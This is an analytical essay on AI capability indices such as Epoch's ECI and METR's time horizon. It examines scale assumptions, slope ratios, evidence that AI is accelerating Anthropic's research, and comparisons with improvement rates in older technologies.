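That defence works only if every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from shifts and stretches. Suppose instead that each benchmark has a rising curve of its own, F_b, so that a model with capability C scores F_b(C). Take any function h that preserves order. Replace every capability C by h(C), and replace every curve F_b by the curve that first undoes h and then applies F_b. The predicted scores are

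F_b(h⁻¹(h(C))) = F_b(C),

exactly as before. No amount of data can then choose between C and h(C), and the scale is only ordinal. Psychometricians have a family of models of this kind, known as Mokken scaling, which assume that success rises with ability but not how. They use such models to rank people and do not read distances from them.

Benchmarks probably do not all share the same shape of curve. If half of a benchmark's questions are easy and half are very hard, scores climb to 50%, stay there while models improve a great deal, and then climb again. A logistic curve has no plateau in the middle, so the fit would treat models at opposite ends of the plateau as nearly equal unless other benchmarks separated them. Even if success on each question followed a logistic curve, the average over many questions generally would not.

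Question-level data show that a single benchmark can measure more than one ability. *BenchMIRT*, published in September 2026 by the nonprofit research institute Ai2, analysed the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It estimates each question's difficulty and how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and it allows for more than one kind of ability. It found two, general reasoning and safety, and some benchmarks measured both. Models with better reasoning tended to score lower on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge that counts a refusal or a wrong answer as the desired result. Ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a safety suite, so the mixture is probably more extreme than in an index built mostly on mathematics, programming and reasoning. Still, a formula with one capability per model does not allow for a benchmark on which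 stronger models do worse.

Some of the scores behind ECI are also far from what the formula predicts. In a 2025 table from Epoch AI, three models have almost exactly the same index value, 138.6, but score 40% (Claude Opus 4.1 on one setting), 64% (o3-mini) and 73% (an early Gemini 2.5 Flash) on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition. The odds of a correct answer differ fourfold between the first and the last. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, a tiny programming model from 2024 with an index of 84.5 scores 35%, about the same as Llama 2 13B, which has an index of 105.4. That 21-point difference in the index is larger than the distance between the two anchors. Scores on individual benchmarks scatter around any general scale. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the problem, but some models have results on only four.

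### Benchmarks written for the models of the day

Questions that every model gets right or every model gets wrong can't be used to tell which model is better. Benchmark makers therefore write and select questions that are difficult for the leading models of the time, and for the same reason Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are not yet saturated. As a result, the questions used to measure models change as the models improve.

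The mix of skills an index tests can change. The Rosetta Stone paper found that Claude models did better than expected for their overall capability on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs, and often worse on GeoBench, a benchmark with images. Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. In a related analysis, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second dimension in the scores, after general capability, which he named "Claudiness" and which combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics. If benchmark makers released five new programming tests next year, the index would probably favour Claude models more, even if the models stayed the same.

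The index also depends on how benchmark makers group their questions. The formula counts a benchmark's average score as one observation, whether the benchmark has 50 questions or 16,000. The paper points out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the fit, even with the same questions and answers. Question-level data would solve this, but many benchmarks do not publish it.

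Discrimination can also change over time. Suppose that capability rises steadily while each new generation of benchmarks packs its questions into a narrower range of difficulty. Scores then rise from near zero to near 100% within months. The fit is meant to attribute this to high discrimination, not fast progress. It can do so if enough models have taken both old and new tests and if the common curve is right, but the models that link two generations often score near the top of one benchmark and the bottom of the next. The three curves in the table disagree most in those regions, and small errors in scores matter most there. For example, the paper's difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, according to the paper itself, since hardly any model yet does well on them.

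School testing has long faced the same difficulty. To follow pupils' progress over several years, testing organisations put the tests for successive grades on a single scale, a procedure called vertical scaling. Neighbouring tests share some questions, which a statistical model uses to link the results. But a mathematics test for eight-year-olds is mostly arithmetic, while one for fourteen-year-olds includes algebra and geometry, so a point at the bottom of the scale does not represent quite the same skill as a point at the top. Depending on how the tests are linked, the gap between strong and weak pupils can appear to widen or narrow as children grow older, and no independent measure of mathematical ability exists to show which method is right.

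School testers also have much better data, often with thousands of pupils answering each question. ECI has about 40 benchmarks, each reduced to one number, and fewer than 200 models in the published fits. But an AI model does not get tired, and a tester can reset it and repeat the same test. Testers could also fill in many of the missing scores for models that remain available. That would make the joins more reliable, though a weak model's zero on a hard benchmark adds little, since many different capability levels would produce the same score.

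### How much survives a different choice

The paper's own checks suggest that one number summarizes the scores fairly well. The formula accounts for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The ranking also matches what users of the models would expect.

A comparison with METR's time horizon is a more demanding test, because the index is fitted without human working times. The paper used about 60% of the models with known horizons to fit a straight line between estimated capability and the logarithm of the horizon, then tested the line on the remaining models. The line accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. The index therefore predicts performance on long software tasks better than most single benchmarks do.

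This agreement is weaker evidence for equal intervals. METR also fits logistic curves, and the line is straight only when minutes are on a log scale. A distortion common to both scales would leave the line straight. Two series that both rise over time also usually remain highly correlated even if one is rescaled nonlinearly.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared ECI with three other measures: the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from individual mathematics questions, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. The first two showed the same faster progress as ECI in recent years, but WeirdML V2 did not. The mathematics index helps check the problem of weights because it uses individual questions instead of benchmark averages. But it uses the same logistic curve as ECI, with varying discriminations. Epoch AI also scaled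 it to 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, so it automatically agrees with ECI at those two points.

The best reply to the objections is that they mostly concern detail. S-curves differ most near 0% and 100%. On the logistic curve, the step from 25% to 50% equals the step from 50% to 75%. On the lopsided curves, one of these steps is about 1.3 times the other, and the factor rises to 1.8 for the wider steps from 5% to 50% and from 50% to 95%. So if most models have middling scores on several benchmarks, the choice of curve bends the scale only slightly, and the overall rise in capability from GPT-4 to the models of 2026 would look much the same.

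A claim that one gap is larger than another is therefore more trustworthy when the reported difference is large. If one gap is five times another on the index, a distortion of 1.8 cannot reverse their order. The claim that Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-5 is 1.2 times GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is much less secure. Epoch AI's 2025 table puts the first GPT-4 at 125.7, so the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 24 points, almost exactly the same as the step from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2. These similar scores don't establish that the two advances were equally large, because the benchmarks that separate each pair of models are mostly different, and only the fitted model connects the two sets of benchmarks.

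### Exponentiating the index

Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, Elo ratings have no true zero, but they are logarithms of strengths that do have one. Exponentiating the index would give the same kind of strength only if all benchmarks had the same discrimination. They do not, so a one-point rise in the index multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a different factor on each benchmark.

As a rough illustration of the differences, scores in Epoch AI's table rise from 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 87% for GPT-5 on the mock AIME, and from 1% to 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The two models are 20 points apart, and over that gap the odds rise about 89-fold on the mock AIME and 33-fold on FrontierMath. On GSM8K, the Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters score 17% and 70% and are 18.4 points apart. The paper's scale sets WinoGrande's discrimination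 to 1. The last column assumes the paper's estimated trend for leading models, 0.55 units or about 13 points a year.

| Benchmark | Points per doubling of the odds | Doubling time of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 16 | 15 months |
| GSM8K | 5.2 | 4.8 months |
| FrontierMath | 4.0 | 3.7 months |
| Mock AIME | 3.1 | 2.9 months |

The three lower rows are each estimated from two models, and rounding especially affects the FrontierMath figure because its starting score is only 1%. Better estimates would change the numbers but not make them equal. The same steady trend in the index implies that the odds double every 15 months on one benchmark and every three months on another.

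An analyst could still calculate e^C and report its doubling time. On the paper's scale, that would be 15 months, the same as the WinoGrande figure, because the paper happened to set the unit by fixing WinoGrande's discrimination at 1. If it had fixed the mock AIME's discrimination at 1 instead, the doubling time would have been three months. The exponentiated index therefore has a log-interval scale at best, and its doubling time depends on the choice of unit.

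One solution is to keep only benchmarks with nearly equal discriminations and fit the basic Rasch model to them. If the model fitted well, the odds of success on all of those benchmarks would have the same doubling time. But the collection would be much smaller and less varied, and the doubling time would describe only success on those questions. Someone interested in mathematical research, for instance, would still need to know how doubled odds on mathematics questions relate to doubled ability in mathematics.

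Another way is to tie the index to an outside quantity. Nguyen and Fithian compare METR's time horizon in this respect with the Lexile Framework, an older system that links readers' ability to the difficulty of texts. METR can express ability in minutes because it has a human completion time for every task. ECI uses no such outside quantity, so it can include dozens of benchmarks that nobody has timed, but its numbers are harder to interpret.

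### Weighted averages and METR's MCI

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a simpler measure, a weighted average of benchmark scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, revises the index with each version. Calculating the average requires no assumption about a common curve, and anyone with the scores and weights can check it. The index also has a definite zero, which is the score of a model that fails everything.

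A ratio of two averages is therefore correct arithmetic, but its value depends largely on the choice of benchmarks. Suppose an older model scores 80% on an easy test and 10% on a hard one, and a newer model scores 90% and 40%. With equal weights, the averages are 45 and 65, a rise of 44%. Now suppose a new version of the index replaces the easy test with a second hard one, on which the models score 5% and 30%. The averages become 7.5 and 35, so the newer model's average is nearly five times the older one's. The newer model's average has also fallen from 65 to 35, so joining the two versions into one series would create a large apparent drop in capability at the revision.

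Weights can also change the order of models. If one model scores 60% and 20% on two tests and another scores 40% and 36%, the first is ahead with equal weights, by 40 to 38. Giving the second test three times the weight puts the other model ahead, by 37 to 30. Within one version, the average can show which model did better on that particular mix and by how many percentage points. The average also has a ceiling of 100, so its growth must slow as models approach full marks, whatever happens to their capability. ECI avoids the ceiling by stretching out the top of each benchmark, but the amount of stretching depends on the assumed curve.

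Whether growth in MCI, a separate index by Kinniment and colleagues, can be expressed as a doubling time depends on how the index's scale is set. If the model estimates ability from successes and failures and lets discrimination vary between tasks, MCI's zero and unit are as arbitrary as ECI's. If all tasks share one discrimination value, an exponentiated MCI would track the odds of success and could have a doubling time. If MCI is tied to human working minutes, its unit is familiar, but it is also subject to the uncertainty in METR's timings of long tasks.

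## Inferring faster progress from a steeper index

An index can start to rise faster even if it has no true zero and so cannot meaningfully double. The slope ratio is the index's rate of rise after some date divided by its rate before that date. If an index gains 10 points one year and 20 the next, its slope ratio is 2, and people usually report that progress has become twice as fast.

Changing the zero and unit of the index, y → ay + b, multiplies both slopes by a, so their ratio stays the same. Bending the scale does not have this property. If an order-preserving function f replaces each value y by f(y), the slope at any level is multiplied by the local steepness of f, written f′(y). This gives

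new slope ratio = old slope ratio × f′(y₂) / f′(y₁),

where y₁ and y₂ are typical levels before and after the break. The ratio changes whenever f stretches one part of the scale more than the other. The next table applies four scales to the same invented results.

| Scale | Start | After one year | After two years | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original index, y | 100 | 110 | 130 | 2 |
| 1.8y + 32 | 212 | 230 | 266 | 2 |
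| 10 · log₂(y − 90) | 33.2 | 43.2 | 53.2 | 1 |
| 100 − 1,000/(y − 90) | 0 | 50 | 75 | 0.5 |

The third scale removes the acceleration and the fourth turns it into a slowdown, although both keep the models in the same order. An analyst who wants to report faster progress therefore needs a reason to believe the index has roughly equal intervals on both sides of the break.

A steeper slope may indicate faster progress even if the index's intervals are not exactly equal. In the comparison of S-curves for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a lopsided curve changed the relative size of two wide steps by a factor of up to 1.8. A distortion that large would reduce a slope ratio of 1.9 to less than 1.1, but would leave a ratio of 4 above 2. Most published slope ratios are closer to 2 than to 4.

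### The bend of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Reasoning models arrived at roughly the same time, and developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

An analyst who reports such a finding may have chosen the break after seeing the data. Suppose an index really rises by 15 points a year and a company releases a model every four months. The true scores are 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120, but errors of two points turn the last two into 113 and 122. The slope after the break is then 1.2 times the slope before it if the break is at the third model, and 2.1 times if it is at the fourth. Anyone who tries several breaks and reports the largest ratio will often find an acceleration even when the true trend is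 a straight line.

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI guarded against this by fitting eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each series and measuring how well they predicted later models. It then added one observation to the early part and repeated the test. On the three measures that showed an acceleration, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

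Sorting models by type avoids the need to search for a break date, though Epoch AI acknowledges that the division between types is not clean. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the analysis does not give a precise growth rate. Frequent releases can look like fast progress. Epoch AI checked for this by interpolating between releases, and its main conclusions did not change.

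Good predictions show that the bend is probably not noise, but a curve can predict a distorted index just as well. Gregory Lewis suggests that new tests produced the bend in both series.

From 2024, benchmark makers released many tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where one would expect reasoning models to do best. An index that contains more of these tests favours those models. The new benchmarks also have higher discrimination, on average about 1.5 times that of benchmarks from before 2024, or about twice as high without the penalty that ECI applies to extreme values. ECI's formula can correct for these differences only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-curve.

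Lewis sees a similar change partway through METR's tasks. About a quarter of them are very short single actions, and most of the rest are whole jobs with many steps. Suppose an agent's success rate on a single step rises from 80% to 90%, which multiplies its odds of success by 2.25. On a job that needs ten such steps in a row, its success rate rises from 11% to 35%, which multiplies its odds by 4.5. In log-odds, the improvement is 1.8 times as large on the job as on the single step. Steady progress could therefore produce a steeper trend once models had mastered the single actions, which happened at about the time of the bend. If so, the bend in METR's series would not be independent confirmation of the bend in ECI.

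The other two measures in Epoch AI's study fit this explanation loosely. WeirdML V2, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark with low discrimination. In the mathematics index, the only benchmark from before 2024 has 30% to 40% lower discrimination than the later ones, and the bend looks smaller than in ECI. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Epoch AI offers another explanation for the WeirdML V2 result. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on such conditions. The series also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

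The two explanations are partly compatible. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may be limited to work like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Under Lewis's explanation, reasoning models would also have made real gains in those skills, but the general index would exaggerate them. A tester could measure any exaggeration by giving models from before and after the break the same questions, chosen so that no model scores near zero or full marks. Few benchmarks cover such a wide range of ability, and Epoch AI names this as the main limit on its analysis.

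Lewis's explanation does not easily account for later changes. By November 2026, METR's time horizon was growing even faster, long after agents had mastered the single actions. But METR had added new tasks by then, which could have put another bend in the scale.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the choice of break

In April 2026, Anthropic published slope ratios in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and risks. It used its own version of ECI, later called AECI. According to the online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and combines them with Epoch AI's public data. Few scores link the internal and public results, so AECI values are not directly comparable with public ones.

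Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a chosen model and one after it.

| Break at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The rates before the break are nearly the same, so almost all the difference comes from the later line. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line covers only two months, so a one-point error in the score at either end changes the yearly rate by about six points. Errors larger than one point are common on such scales. In the public index, for example, Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4.

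A one-off jump can also look like a change of slope. Suppose that an index rises by v points a year throughout but jumps by s points soon after the break. An analyst who draws a line from the break to a model released Δt years later will find a slope ratio of

1 + s / (v · Δt).

If v is 15 and s is 6, the ratio is 3.4 after two months, 2.1 after four and a half months, and 1.4 after a year. The later lines in Anthropic's two fits cover periods about as long as the first two, so a single jump could explain most of the difference between the two fits' slope ratios. A lasting acceleration would instead give about the same ratio however long the analyst waited.

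In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives two reasons to expect a jump. Anthropic had been behind other companies on ECI and may simply have caught up. It may also have used an unusually large amount of training compute, since Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it is much larger. A company can bring forward future gains by sharply increasing compute, but it cannot keep increasing compute at that rate.

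The next model's score supported this view. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored only 1.0 point above the line through Anthropic's earlier leading models, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of trend. Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio because Anthropic fits the trend only to models that set a new record.

Anthropic attributed the gains in Mythos Preview to human research, without giving details, and was unsure whether the faster pace would last. One model was too little evidence to settle the question.

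### Anthropic's models after a further six months

METR had more models to work with when it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup factor of 1.3 or 3.

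Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind this estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

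The public part of the case rests mainly on AECI, which METR found had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method matters at least as much as random error. Neither range accounts for every way the scale could be distorted.

Including models from all developers lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons for the gap. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, in which case part of the company's apparent acceleration would be measurement error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case benchmark tuning would distort the all-developer figure instead.

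A single jump now fits less well than it did in April. With the numbers in the earlier example, it would produce a slope ratio of about 1.4 after a year, slightly below METR's confidence interval. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a jump at Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after, can still explain the public models. It does not fit the unreleased models that METR included, which raise the estimated slope ratio to 1.9 from the roughly 1.7 reported in one of Anthropic's recent system cards.

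A jump and an acceleration may both have happened. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart in several ways, with the help of Claude Opus 5.5. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the points quite well. Delaying the change of slope by ten weeks, to give researchers time to use the new model, raised the ratio to 1.69. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

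The choice of models also changes the slope. Without the larger Mythos models, dprkay's line for recent models rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. The two lines would soon cross if both continued, so at least one of these rates is probably temporary. The smaller models may be catching up by learning from the output of the larger ones. Two of the unreleased models also have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay thinks they are different versions of those models. If so, they add less independent evidence than separate models would.

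METR's conclusion rests on more than AECI. Anthropic gave METR data on each main stage of training, analyses of how much AI speeds up research, and forecasts of a future model's results. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details could help its competitors move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe the important redactions in general terms. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

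Outsiders can therefore examine the slope ratio in some detail but must rely on METR's judgement for the rest. That judgement deserves some weight, because METR saw the evidence and had no financial stake in the answer, but it cannot replace data that other researchers could reanalyse.

### How much of the change comes from AI

A steeper index does not show what made it steeper. Companies add computing power and staff every year, and this steady growth helps to produce the usual slope. An input can explain an acceleration only if it grows faster than before or becomes more effective. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change at Anthropic.

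METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but considers this very uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster pace in late 2025. Anthropic redacted the main reasons for the 80% figure. Two of the eleven staff researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring as another explanation, and one favoured a factor unrelated to AI, which Anthropic also redacted.

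*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's estimates that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. One can get this figure from the slope ratio of 1.9. The increase over the old rate is 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate from 1 to about 1.7. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.6, before allowing for any error in the 80% share.

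In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must speed up the researchers themselves. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the hidden evidence, treats overall progress as growth in effective compute. Suppose training compute and better methods each used to contribute half of this growth. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast for total growth to double. To allow for other splits between compute and methods, and for causes besides AI, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

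Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so speeding up their labour has diminishing returns. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experimental compute are equally important, and labour must become four to nine times faster, which is the square of the required improvement. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

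The agreement between ten and twelve offers limited reassurance, because the result depends heavily on the model used. Anthropic had previously estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a speed-up of about 40 times. The calculation also assumes that AECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If newer benchmarks exaggerate recent gains, effective compute has accelerated by less than AECI. If the true slope ratio were 1.5, for example, then with equal shares the methods would have to improve only twice as fast, and researchers would need to work four times as fast instead of nine, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find.

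These uncertainties matter because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses a ratio of 2 in its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company reaches this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed their early warning threshold, though it agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low.

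METR's slope ratio of 1.9 is too uncertain to show which side of such a line Anthropic falls on. The ratio also depends on the comparison period, which begins in March 2024, just before ECI itself began rising faster. If both accelerations were real and the scales were comparable, Anthropic's current pace would be nearly four times the industry's pace before April 2024. If new benchmarks caused the first acceleration, that figure would partly reflect a change in the tests rather than progress.

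### A steady index at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

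A straight trend line depends on the index's scale as much as a bend does. If DeepMind's index compresses differences between strong models, a real acceleration could look like steady progress. dprkay raises the possibility that ECI-like indices tend to produce straight lines because benchmark makers write new tests in response to each generation of models.

Argon raises the same problem as Mythos Preview. Both models scored above an earlier trend, and each model's developer attributed this to something other than AI speeding up research. DeepMind may be right that Argon reflects a one-off increase in investment, but one model cannot show this. If Argon's successors stay on the old trend line, or run parallel to it at a higher level, a one-off jump is the better explanation. If they move steadily further above it, progress has accelerated.

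Even on a perfect scale, a constant slope would not show that AI contributes nothing. If ideas are getting harder to find, as Cotra argues, a company needs more and more research effort to maintain the same pace. AI could supply that extra effort and keep the index rising steadily when it would otherwise have slowed. AI's limited independence in DeepMind's coding work is therefore more direct evidence about its contribution than the constant slope is, although coding is only one part of research.

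DeepMind's own account has also become less clear. In an interview published on 29 November and reported by The News International, DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. His claim is compatible with a steady index if AI has replaced other sources of progress. It could also mean that the pace changed after October, or that he was using a looser standard than the earlier report. To tell which explanation is right, outsiders would need the index values for successive models, the benchmarks behind them and the compute used to train each model.

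## Comparing growth rates between measures and with older technologies

A steady rise on a capability index, like the one Google DeepMind reported, can describe the same progress as a time horizon that doubles every few months. Suppose that the logarithm of the time horizon h rises in a straight line with an index C:

ln h = a + b·C.

If the index gains v points a year, ln h gains b·v a year, so the horizon grows exponentially and doubles every

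T = 12 · ln 2 / (b·v) months.

T does not depend on the index's arbitrary zero and unit. Doubling every index score, for example, doubles v and halves b. T is therefore a meaningful doubling time for human working minutes, but the index itself still has no doubling time.

### From index points to minutes

When Epoch AI launched ECI, its rule of thumb was that five points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a five-point rise takes 4.3 months. The next table extends both trends from GPT-5, which has an ECI score of 150 and a time horizon of about 2.3 hours.

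| Months after GPT-5 | Index | Gain | Time horizon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | – | 2.3 hours | – |
| 4.3 | 155 | 5 | 4.6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 8.6 | 160 | 5 | 9.1 hours | 4.6 hours |
| 12.9 | 165 | 5 | 18.3 hours | 9.1 hours |
| 17.1 | 170 | 5 | 36.5 hours | 18.3 hours |

The index forms a straight line on an ordinary chart, while the horizon curves steeply upwards. The horizon also forms a straight line when hours are plotted on a logarithmic axis.

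*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a fitted version of this relation, on the paper's own capability scale:

h = exp(3.69·C − 4.58) minutes.

For GPT-5, which has a capability of 2.65, the formula gives a time horizon of about 181 minutes, while METR measured 137. The time horizon doubles each time capability rises by ln 2 / 3.69, or 0.19 of the paper's units. That is about 4.5 points on the published index, close to the five points in Epoch AI's rule.

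The paper estimates that leading models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. With the fitted constants, this means the horizon doubles every 4.1 months, with a range of 3.4 to 5.0 months across the interval. This agrees with a footnote that gives about four months, rather than the main text, which gives about five. The paper's long-range forecast is also hard to reproduce. It predicts a capability of 4.4 by October 2028 and converts this to a horizon of 17 weeks, but the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 48 40-hour weeks or 11 weeks around the clock.

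METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months as reported by Kinniment and colleagues, is fairly close to all of these figures. If the index rises by 14 points a year, this doubling time implies 4.2 points per doubling. But the conversion comes from models with horizons of a few hours or less, so applying it to stronger models assumes the same line continues.

### The test on Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview seemed to offer a test of that assumption. One forecast from spring 2026 started with Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours and a doubling time of three months, and divided the doubling time by 4.28, the larger of Anthropic's two slope ratios, to get 0.7 months. The two models were two months apart, enough for 2.86 doublings, so the forecast for Mythos Preview was about 87 hours. METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55.

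The forecast was above the top of METR's interval, but most of the excess came from the slope ratio. On Anthropic's chart, Mythos Preview scored roughly 7 or 8 points above Opus 4.6, while the steep fitted line implies a gain of 11 points in two months. The forecast also assumed about 3.9 points per doubling instead of the five in Epoch AI's rule. Applying that rule to the gain on the chart gives 32 to 36 hours, well inside METR's interval. This is only a rough check, because Anthropic's version of the index uses different benchmarks from the public one.

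Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, fitted a similar relation to 19 models and predicted a horizon of about 16 hours before METR published its result. The line fitted the 14 reasoning models closely (R² = 0.977). METR also reported 16 hours, but as a lower bound, so its result is just as consistent with a true horizon of 30 hours.

METR's tasks could not distinguish between these predictions. The Decoder reports that METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026 and said the result was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, contains the interval for Mythos Preview.

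A forum post from April, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, had anticipated this problem. It predicted that METR would find Mythos Preview significantly better than Opus 4.5, but not significantly better than Opus 4.6. It also cited MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark on which Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program. Epoch AI believed this would take an engineer weeks, far longer than the model's 12-hour horizon. The suite therefore had too few long tasks to test the conversion, though 87 hours was probably too high anyway.

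A conversion that works on METR's tasks may still fail on other work. In November 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from ECI with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's horizon and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or nearly two years of progress at 4.3 months per doubling.

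A constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. If that continues, a point of ECI will correspond to a different proportional gain in each kind of work. A few months of data can't establish this, and the companies may not define task length or success the way METR does.

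### What studies of older technologies measured

Researchers have compared rates of improvement across technologies for decades, and their criteria for selecting data show what such comparisons need. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) collected data on the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. It included only technologies that kept the same functional unit throughout and had at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and production.

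Farmer and Lafond used a closely related collection of 66 cost series in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement and dropped the other 13, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. The median rate of decline for the 53 is about 0.07 a year on a logarithmic scale, which halves the cost in about ten years. Dropping the 13 makes progress look faster than it would across all 66. Most of the series are for chemicals.

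A second group of studies measures performance. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, examined 28 kinds of technology and found that an exponential curve fitted all of them well. According to *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017), their data contain 71 measures, usually expressed per dollar or per unit of another constraint such as volume. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, published an expanded version of the data, in which the middle rate of improvement is about 0.15 a year, a doubling time of 4.7 years.

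The next table takes its costs from Farmer and Lafond and its performance figures from Triulzi and Magee.

| Technology | What the series measures | Yearly rate | Time to halve or double |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | Cost | 0.84 | 10 months |
| Optical telecommunications | Data rate × distance per dollar | 0.65 | 13 months |
| Transistors | Cost | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Microprocessors | Transistors per chip | 0.36 | 23 months |
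| Solar modules | Cost | 0.10 | 7 years |
| Batteries | Energy stored per kilogram | 0.07 | 10 years |
| Electric motors | Power per kilogram | 0.03 | 22 years |
| Hybrid corn | Bushels per acre | 0.01 | 58 years |

Researchers selected these technologies largely because data on them existed. A broader set of improvement rates covers 1,757 technologies, but these rates are estimated from patents instead of measured from performance. The technology-policy think tank ITIF (2020) reports that more than 60% of these 1,757 technologies improved by less than 12.5% a year.

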